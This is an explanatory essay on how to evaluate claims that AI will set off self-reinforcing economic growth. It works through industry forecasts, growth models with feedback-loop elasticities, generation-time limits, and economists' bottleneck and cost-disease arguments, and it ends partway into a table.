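# How to evaluate claims that AI will set off self-reinforcing economic growth

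## What the claim says and how to make it testable

Self-reinforcing growth from artificial intelligence (AI) is the hypothesis that better AI raises economic output and part of the extra output pays for more and better AI, so growth keeps speeding up. The idea comes partly from growth economists, who have long treated new technology as something an economy produces with research labour. On that view, anything that does research can change the growth rate. The idea also comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

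People judge the hypothesis against a history of slow, steady growth. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts growth in output per person in the most advanced economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up.

### The growth figures in circulation

Several people who build AI systems expect annual growth far above 2 percent. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a digest of a September 2026 article by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, collects three forecasts: 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic; 30 percent and more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI; and "economic doublings" in the 2030s from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

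Amodei has given more than one range for annual growth. In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he spoke of 10 to 20 percent and ruled out 300 percent. He also worried that Silicon Valley might grow at 50 percent while other places grew little faster than they do now. The lower range comes from an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*. Amodei reasoned that if the AI industry added $1 trillion of revenue a year to an American economy of 20 to 30 trillion, growth would have to rise by a few percentage points. But revenue does not translate directly into gross domestic product (GDP), since some of those sales would replace spending on other things.

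Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see" growth rates of 30 percent. This wording presents such growth as possible but does not commit him to a probability.

In a post that Elon Musk endorsed, Douglas advised building "economic doublings" into one's picture of the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas did not say how often the economy would double. Two doublings over a decade require annual growth of 14.9 percent, and three require 23.1 percent. Growth would be 100 percent a year only if the economy doubled every year.

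Musk was more specific in a post of 24 December 2025, reproduced by ForkLog. He predicted that double-digit growth would arrive in 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. The first claim has a threshold and a deadline of June 2027, although ForkLog added the words "United States GDP". The second holds only if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth, which is much of what economists dispute.

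Insiders do not all agree, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts economic growth of 3 to 5 percent in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*.

### A higher level, a higher rate and a rising rate

Compound growth makes these figures further apart than they look.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
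| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Growth of any of these sizes can come about in different ways. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows at 2 percent a year, so that output reaches 135 after 15 years. If AI makes the economy 10 percent more productive and firms take five years to adopt it, growth runs at about 4 percent during those five years and then returns to 2 percent. Output after 15 years is 148 instead of 135, but AI has not raised the growth rate beyond the adoption period.

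If AI instead permanently raises growth to 4.7 percent, output ends at 200. If growth rises by one percentage point every year, from 2 percent in the first year to 16 percent in the fifteenth, output ends at 360 and growth is still rising. Only the last path matches the hypothesis of a self-reinforcing loop.

The three are easy to confuse while they are happening. During the five years of adoption, nobody could tell from the growth figures alone whether the 4 percent would last. Comparing only the start and end points is misleading too, because constant growth of 8.9 percent would also take the economy from 100 to about 360, without any acceleration.

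Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of a level effect. It raised productivity growth while it spread. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. They contrast the light bulb with technologies whose effect on growth lasts longer, and regard AI's effect on innovation as the open question.

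Some published figures give the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030 than on the comparison path. Spread over four years, that would be about 7 percent a year on top of the comparison path's growth. The figure doesn't cover growth after 2030.

Economists who study the upper end of the range use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster than today's. Open Philanthropy defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which real gross world product must rise, within a year, above 130 percent of its previous maximum. Using the previous maximum excludes recoveries, such as when an economy falls from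 100 to 75 and then grows by a third to return to 100.

Explosive growth is different from accelerating growth. Growth could settle at a constant 30 percent a year, or it could accelerate for decades from 2 percent and never reach 10 percent.

### When a loop speeds growth up

In a feedback loop, what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably sit in such loops, and that AI has done so for a long time. The existence of a loop is therefore little evidence that AI will set off self-reinforcing growth. The loop's strength matters, and economists express it with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another.

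In the simplest loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. The elasticity *a* is the percentage rise in capability from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, and *b* is the percentage rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement from a 1 percent gain in capability. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent.

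There is a second influence. Past discoveries affect the next ones directly, by supplying tools for them or by using up the easy finds. Call that elasticity *s*. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself when *s* + *ab* is greater than one. As long as *s* is below one, the same condition can be written as

loop strength = *ab* / (1 − *s*) > 1.

With *s* at 0.4, the example has a loop strength of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, which is too weak. If AI became twice as useful to research, raising *b* to 1.0, the strength would be 1.33.

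One is the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. Below one, each proportional gain in the technology takes longer to arrive than the last. At exactly one, the growth rate is constant, and above one, each gain arrives sooner than the last. The figures below follow an index of AI technology that starts at 1 and grows at 4 percent a year, with continuous compounding, no other feedback (*s* = 0), and all outside inputs held fixed.

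| Loop strength | Growth at start | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 40 years | Level after 20 years | Level after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 6.7% | 20% | 2.8 | 25 |

After 20 years, the technology is only about 40 percent more advanced with the strongest loop than with the weakest. After 40 years it is nearly eight times as advanced, and in year 50 the formula gives infinity for the strongest loop. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Nothing in the physical world would follow the curve that far, because the elasticities would change along the way, so a loop strength above one applies only for a period, which may be short.

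Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the growth rate would keep rising even if nobody added researchers or chips from outside the loop. This condition is easy to overlook. AI companies add many of both every year, so progress can be fast, and even accelerate, while the loop strength is well below one.

### Why AI that helps to build AI need not accelerate

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines. In the terms above, he had shown only that *b* is greater than zero. Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each new idea were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

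Measures of AI's help also overstate its effect on research as a whole. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of researchers' work. If it took half of their time before AI, the standard Cobb-Douglas formula (which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results) implies that eight times the code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. METR estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large increase in the level of output, but it doesn't show whether the next model will add another gain of the same size.

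Bottlenecks are inputs or tasks that limit the total however abundant everything else becomes. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, and no improvement to that process alone can quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the part that AI is good at, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

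Lastly, the research loop could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result, but improve much more slowly at the broader range of work that makes up GDP.

### Three loops that go by the same name

In the loop described so far, AI improves the research methods that produce the next AI. This does not require a rise in GDP or any customers.

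A second loop runs through reinvestment. More capable AI earns more, the earnings buy computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI firms. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. One firm can grow this way by drawing money from the rest of the economy, but the world as a whole cannot. Amodei estimates that computing power is growing about threefold a year. He doesn't expect the economy to keep up, so he concludes that economic growth will eventually cap the growth of computing power.

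Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, helps distinguish the two loops. Suppose output grows by 4 percent while capital grows by 5 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital receives two fifths of income and labour the rest. Capital then contributes 2 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.6, which leaves 1.4 points for TFP. New data centres count first as capital, while better methods raise TFP because they get more out of the same machines and people.

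The strengths of the two kinds of loop add together, so a research loop of 0.7 and reinvestment loops totalling 0.4 would each fade alone but accelerate when combined. The reinvestment loops work more slowly, because someone has to earn the money and build the data centres first.

The third loop reduces spending. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers earn and spend less, firms with weaker sales cut more jobs and investment, and spending falls again. People buy less even though the economy's capacity to produce may still be growing. The loop sustains itself only if the income lost from wages is not spent instead by the owners of AI, by investors or by the state. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes the journalist Timothy Lee's complaint that people predict mass unemployment without considering fiscal and monetary policy.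 That is a fair objection to a forecast that stops at the lost jobs, but it does not settle whether governments would act quickly enough.

### Questions that make a slogan testable

Most of the claims quoted above lack at least one part that a test would need. Five questions bring the gaps out.

- Which variable, and where? GDP, GDP per person, TFP, one firm's revenue and the capability of AI models can all move differently. Place matters as well. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu notes that double-digit growth has occurred many times in economies catching up with richer ones, so another such case would say little about AI.
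- What threshold? The Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over two decades. Variable, place and period are all there, but one respondent may have half a percentage point in mind and another ten.
- By when? "The 2030s" will do if the claim also fixes the first and last years of the comparison.
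- Under what conditions? In a model built by Epoch AI, a research institute, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. This is a conditional statement, and a slow decade in which AI automated 5 percent of tasks would not touch it.
- What would count against it? The person making the claim should answer this before the data arrive.

Douglas's claim about doublings would be testable if it were worded, for example, as "real US GDP in 2039 will be at least four times its 2029 level." If GDP only tripled, the growth would be impressive, but the claim would still have failed.

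The loop is harder to test than its outcome, since nobody will hold the world's supply of chips and researchers fixed to test it. Rapid AI progress in a year when computing power tripled is weak evidence for a strong loop. Nor does flat GDP count for much against a loop confined to research. A slowdown in the supply of chips would be more informative. If AI progress then slowed about as much, the loop was not sustaining it.

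## The case that AI closes the loop

The economic case for self-reinforcing growth rests on the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain why growth is steady. In this model, research produces new technology, and the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. "Semi-endogenous" means that the model explains technology from within but takes population growth as given. Economists who think AI could accelerate growth keep most of this model but drop the assumption that researchers have to be people.

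### Why growth is steady while researchers are people

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's central equation in this form:

new technology per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much progress.

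The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity *s* in the loop-strength formula. It measures the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. Jones assumes that β is positive, so ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and the same research effort yields a smaller percentage gain.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

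growth rate of technology = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

This rate is constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology, so in the long run

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about one third for the economy as a whole. If λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, technology grows by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 3 percent. Faster growth would not last. If technology grew by 2 percent a year, *A*^3 would rise by about 6 percent and the number of researchers by only 3 percent, so technology growth would slip to 1.94 percent the next year and keep falling towards 1 percent. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology growth would fall from 1 percent to 0.25 percent within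 a century.

The model therefore predicts slower growth in a world without advanced AI. The UN expects population growth to slow, and growth in the number of researchers would presumably slow with it. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that semi-endogenous models correctly explain recent growth. He expects growth in income per person to slow this century unless something else changes.

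### Letting output buy the researchers

For most of history, on Davidson's account, extra output did produce extra researchers. More food allowed more people to live, some of them had ideas, and the ideas raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then made people wealthier and better educated but no longer made them more numerous. (How well this account fits the ancient data is a separate dispute.)

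AI that can do people's work would restore the missing link, because firms can spend output on more AI. Davidson's argument relies on what economists call increasing returns. Doubling an economy's factories and workers about doubles its output, even without new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design. If technology doubles as well, output roughly quadruples. So when all three inputs grow with output, each round of growth can be larger than the last, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly.

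The semi-endogenous model shows how quickly is too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. The number of AI researchers is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is computing power and *A* is now the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

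With computing power held fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, so the loop strength is simply λ/β.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that the same threshold applies to research in the economy at large. Suppose machines do the research while production still needs workers. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by about 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. These machines raise research by λ percent, while ideas become β percent harder to find. With λ/β at one third, the loop is far too weak to accelerate. Automating research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, and if the population were constant, growth would still fade.

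The transition could still be fast. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. If that continued, there would be 64 times as many virtual researchers after five years. If total research effort rose permanently by a factor of 64, the example with λ = 1 and β = 3 implies that technology would end up four times as advanced as otherwise, with rapid growth during the transition.

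Estimates from human research may also understate λ/β for machines. Hiring more scientists adds separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas more computing power can go into one larger system. A large AI model might consider combinations of ideas that no human could hold in mind. A country that expands its research workforce also has to recruit people of lower average ability, while a laboratory can copy its best model. But Trammell and Korinek point out that research may need information that only real economic activity generates. Millions of virtual scientists would then have to wait for the economy to supply it.

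### What happens if machines do the production

Machines have been taking over production tasks for two centuries without accelerating growth in the leading economies. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) offers an explanation based on a model in which output requires many different tasks, machines can do some of them, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. In the model, each time machines take over a task, people concentrate on those that remain.

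How much automation helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, the ease with which more of one task makes up for less of another. If this elasticity is one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as making workers 2 percent more productive each year. Given enough capital, output per person then grows at a constant 2 percent. This source of growth stops if automation stops. Ordinary automation therefore produces steady growth in this model, and only much faster or complete automation would change that.

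Trammell and Korinek examine complete automation of production. Once machines can do every task, they can make more machines, and capital can grow without more workers. Suppose that each year machines produce output equal to their own value, their owners reinvest 30 percent of that output, and 10 percent of the machines wear out. The capital stock then grows by 20 percent a year with no improvement in technology. If technology improves until machines produce twice their value each year, growth rises to 50 percent.

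This result needs no assumption about how hard ideas are to find, and Trammell and Korinek regard it as more robust than any result about automated research. It casts some doubt on the common account in which AI research takes off first and the economy follows, since automating research is the less certain route to explosive growth.

Natural resources weaken the result but do not remove it. Land and minerals receive less than 5 percent of income. If they remain necessary and keep a 5 percent share, the growth rate with a constant population settles at

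growth rate of output = growth rate of technology / (1 − capital's share of income).

If technology grows 1.33 percent a year, output grows 2 percent a year when capital's share is one third and almost 27 percent when it is 95 percent. The higher rate is close to explosive, but it is constant, so growth is not self-accelerating.

Full automation may not need a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek show that as an economy accumulates capital, wages rise until expensive robots become worth buying. If capital receives a third of income, their formula implies that a robot that replaces one worker pays for itself once capital per worker reaches half the robot's price, or $500,000 for a million-dollar robot. The formula doesn't give a date for this, and the argument holds only if someone can build such a robot at some price.

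### Automating part of both

Aghion and colleagues also found that growth can accelerate when machines do only part of the work in production and research. The derivation needs two elasticities. Let α be the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital, and ξ the percentage rise in research progress from 1 percent more capital. With a fixed population,

output ∝ *A* × *K*^α

growth rate of *A* ∝ *K*^ξ / *A*^β

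where *K* is capital and ∝ means "is proportional to". If people reinvest a constant share of output, capital roughly keeps pace with output, so *K* ∝ *A* × *K*^α. Collecting the terms in *K* gives *K* ∝ *A*^(1/(1−α)). A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore raises capital by more than 1 percent, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. Substituting this into the research equation gives

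growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Growth accelerates when ξ/(1−α) is greater than β, or equivalently, when the loop strength ξ/(β(1−α)) is greater than 1. The table keeps β at 3.

| Elasticity of output to capital (α) | Loop strength, research fully automated (ξ = 1) | Loop strength, research half automated (ξ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
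| 0.85 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The top row corresponds roughly to production today. Its loop strength is 0.5 rather than the earlier one third because *A* here makes both capital and labour more productive. As machines take over more of production, α rises and the loop strengthens, slowly at first and then very quickly. Growth can accelerate without full automation of either production or research. But with these values, even if research were fully automated, α would have to double from one third to two thirds before growth accelerated.

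The derivation assumes that more research effort always brings faster progress. If experiments must be done in sequence, growth may approach a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. The derivation also assumes that someone keeps paying for the research. A firm that invents a better product earns profits only until a rival overtakes it, and faster innovation shortens that period. Aghion and colleagues constructed a case in which automating one stage of research lowers growth, because firms then have less reason to invest in the other stage.

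Davidson did not treat the models as decisive. In 2021 he put the probability of explosive growth at more than one third if AI robots could do every human job more cheaply than people. He estimated the probability of such robots separately. He accepted that a few essential tasks might hold growth back, but thought it less than 50 percent likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth. He was less worried about diminishing returns to research, because the models that produce explosive growth already include them.

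### A network of research fields

The models so far treat technology as a single quantity, although ideas may be much harder to find in some fields than in others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better chips let AI laboratories run more experiments.

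These economists distinguish two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up research in another, as better software and hardware provide more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. By "explosive" they mean growth whose rate keeps rising, not growth above 30 percent.

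A smaller version with three fields (AI software, chips and everything else) shows how the loops combine. The amount of AI research labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars the economy can spend. If this labour increases by 1 percent, each field advances by an amount that depends on how much of its research is automated and how quickly its ideas get harder to find. These advances then increase AI research labour again. If their combined effect is an increase of more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the one before.

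Each field's contribution to the loop strength is therefore

automated share × λ/β × percentage rise in AI research labour from a 1 percent advance in the field.

Trammell and Korinek derive a λ/β of about 5 for chips, assuming that the chip industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere. For software they report a value above one, but the example uses 0.8 so that software alone cannot sustain acceleration. It uses one third for the rest of the economy. A 1 percent advance in software or chips provides 1 percent more AI research labour. A 1 percent advance in the rest of the economy provides 1.5 percent more, because capital accumulates as output rises.

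| Research field | All research automated | Software only | Software fully, others 5% | 10% in every field | 20% in every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Chips | 5.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loop strength | 6.30 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

Fully automating software research isn't enough here to take the loop past one, but adding 5 percent automation in other fields is. Five percent automation means that 1 percent more AI labour raises a field's research effort by 0.05 percent. About 16 percent automation in every field, including software, would also be enough.

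Chips account for most of the effect. If their λ/β were 2 instead of 5, because chipmakers had relied on progress in other industries, the result for 5 percent automation would fall to 0.93 and growth would not accelerate. The threshold for equal automation in every field would rise from 16 to 30 percent. A small amount of automation can therefore have a large effect, but only if research in the right field has high returns.

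Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated, the simulation reaches a singularity, where the mathematical solution goes to infinity, within six years. They also report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much of the dispute with more sceptical economists is about this condition.

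The time is short in large part because AI is already improving quickly. If the growth rate of a technology rises in proportion to *A*^0.2, the time to the singularity is 1 divided by the product of 0.2 and the initial growth rate. A technology that improves at 4 percent a year would take 125 years. Software whose efficiency doubles every year, a continuously compounded rate of 69 percent, would take about seven.

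The six-year result assumes complete automation of software research and five percent automation elsewhere, and the simulation does not estimate how likely either is. Five percent sounds modest, but completely automating software research is demanding, since the task that is hardest to automate may also be the one on which the rest depend.

### Ord's objection about the time each turn takes

The equations above all unrealistically assume that each improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. Developers have to train a model before they can use it, and chips have to be designed and manufactured. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

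A technology's level, *A*, might start at 1 and grow at a rate of *A*^2 per year. If improvements feed back continuously, *A* becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the developers can use their improvements only at the end of each year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, because the multiple rises each year. But *A* is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of finite gains have been added by then.

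A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the length of each turn must shrink toward zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

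Now suppose no turn can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, and every later one takes 0.25. After four years, computing speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. A year later, it is 512 times its starting level. Growth is no longer accelerating, but computing speed still increases 16-fold every year.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. The software around a model can change in seconds, but a better method of training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements without progress in the slow ones. He describes a plausible path on which progress accelerates as AI replaces slow human steps, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually levels off.

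Most of the case for explosive growth survives this objection, since its proponents do not expect output to become infinite. Output can grow by 30 percent a year even if each turn of the loop takes time. At that rate, a loop that takes two years must multiply output by 1.69 each turn, and one that takes five years, because it includes power stations and chip factories, must multiply it by 3.71.

The objection does weaken any predicted date for a singularity. On a simple path that reaches infinity after six years, the growth rate doubles in the first three years, again in the next 18 months, and again in the nine months after that. The early doublings may be realistic if AI can shorten the research cycle that much. The later ones require developers to complete the loop in weeks, then days, then seconds.

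Ord treats a measured loop strength above one as only limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below one as limited evidence against it, because returns may change beyond the observed range. Progress could be hard to manage even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI laboratories to report how long each turn of their development loop currently takes.

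## The case that bottlenecks keep growth in single digits

Economists can expect single-digit growth without rejecting the models that produce explosive growth. Moll and Imas write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent a year, and that a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce an AI-driven explosion. They also think that AI's capabilities are already exploding. But they doubt that GDP will follow, because an economy needs many kinds of work, and making one kind almost free does not supply the rest.

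Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the steps that still need a person "weak links". He considers it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

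### Why the slowest tasks limit output

Suppose an economy needs two equally important groups of tasks, desk work and hands-on work. Let *D* and *H* be the amounts of each, both starting at 100. The standard formula for combining them is

output = [½ × *D*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. If σ is 0.5, every exponent equals −1 and the formula becomes

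output = 2 / (1/*D* + 1/*H*).

Output starts at 100. The table shows how it changes when AI makes desk work more productive while the amount of hands-on work stays the same.

| Productivity of desk work | Output | Desk work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 133 | 33% |
| 10 | 182 | 9% |
| 100 | 198 | 1% |
| Infinite | 200 | 0% |

As desk work becomes infinitely productive, 1/*D* falls to zero, but 1/*H* stays at 0.01, so output only doubles. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. Output has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below one, in which case economists call the tasks complementary. If σ were one or more, infinite productivity in one group would make total output infinite.

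The ceiling of 200 assumes that the former desk workers do nothing else. If they all moved to hands-on work and were equally good at it, *H* would double, and output would reach 400. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so an economy might approach the first ceiling long before the second.

Output can grow rapidly until it reaches a ceiling. Going from 100 to 400 takes growth of 14.9 percent a year over ten years, but only 4.7 percent over 30. Erdil and Besiroglu rely partly on this point, since one of their three drivers of explosive growth is a dramatic rise in output over a brief period of rapid automation. Weak links of this kind keep growth in single digits only if automation is slow or the ceiling is low.

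### Baumol's cost disease

The last column of the table shows an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many hours of labour as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which need less and less labour. Baumol called this the "cost disease". As a result, a growing share of spending goes to the work whose productivity improves most slowly.

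GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each kind of output, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose AI makes desk work 30 percent more productive every year and hands-on work does not improve. At first, half of all spending goes to desk work, so the economy grows by about 15 percent a year. After nine years desk work is ten times as productive, but it has become so cheap that it receives only 9 percent of spending, and growth is below 3 percent. After 18 years growth is about 0.3 percent, even though AI is still improving desk work by 30 percent a year.

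Computers seem to have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, businesses would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. The recent surge in spending on data centres might reverse the trend, and a lasting rise in computing's share would be evidence against the sceptics.

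The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a rougher version of the argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity in all three would raise total output by only 20 percent. If tasks are complementary, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output would rise by only 11 percent before any workers changed jobs.

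### How strong the weak links are

Everything so far depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for people, which find values between about 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because the studies also count cases where businesses hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is. The table applies their formula to infinitely productive AI, assuming no workers change jobs.

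| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour, a third of GDP | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The second row is their rough stand-in for all cognitive work. They round the first figure down to 18 percent. A one-off gain of 19 percent, spread over ten years, adds less than two percentage points to annual growth. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

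To measure how much weak links mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti broke down American growth since 1950. TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year. They calculate that at least 87 percent of this growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but no more tasks had been automated after 1950. This suggests that better machines contribute little to growth unless they also spread to new tasks.

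This calculation, too, relies on a weak input. No dataset records the share of tasks machines performed each year, so Jones and Tonetti got the figures from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Using them, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation proceeded half as fast as the figures imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

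They then simulated the future with a model in which machines gradually take over production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and goes to infinity around 2060.

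The second simulation shows that weak links alone do not guarantee single-digit growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which discusses a different version of the paper, reports growth of 13 percent by 2040 in its fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects more generally that parameters fitted to past automation may not hold for AI. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this with their computer-industry case, but nobody knows whether that case is too fast or too slow.

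### If some tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti also tested what happens if machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they assume to be 0.5 percent a year. This limit prevents self-sustaining acceleration only in the very long run. When AI follows the historical pattern, the paths with and without the limit are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

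Even if AI can never do some tasks, growth could still be explosive for a period before those tasks limit it. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes a model by Davidson in which larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks, and adds a limit on the share of tasks that AI can ever do.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak annual growth | Years of double-digit growth |
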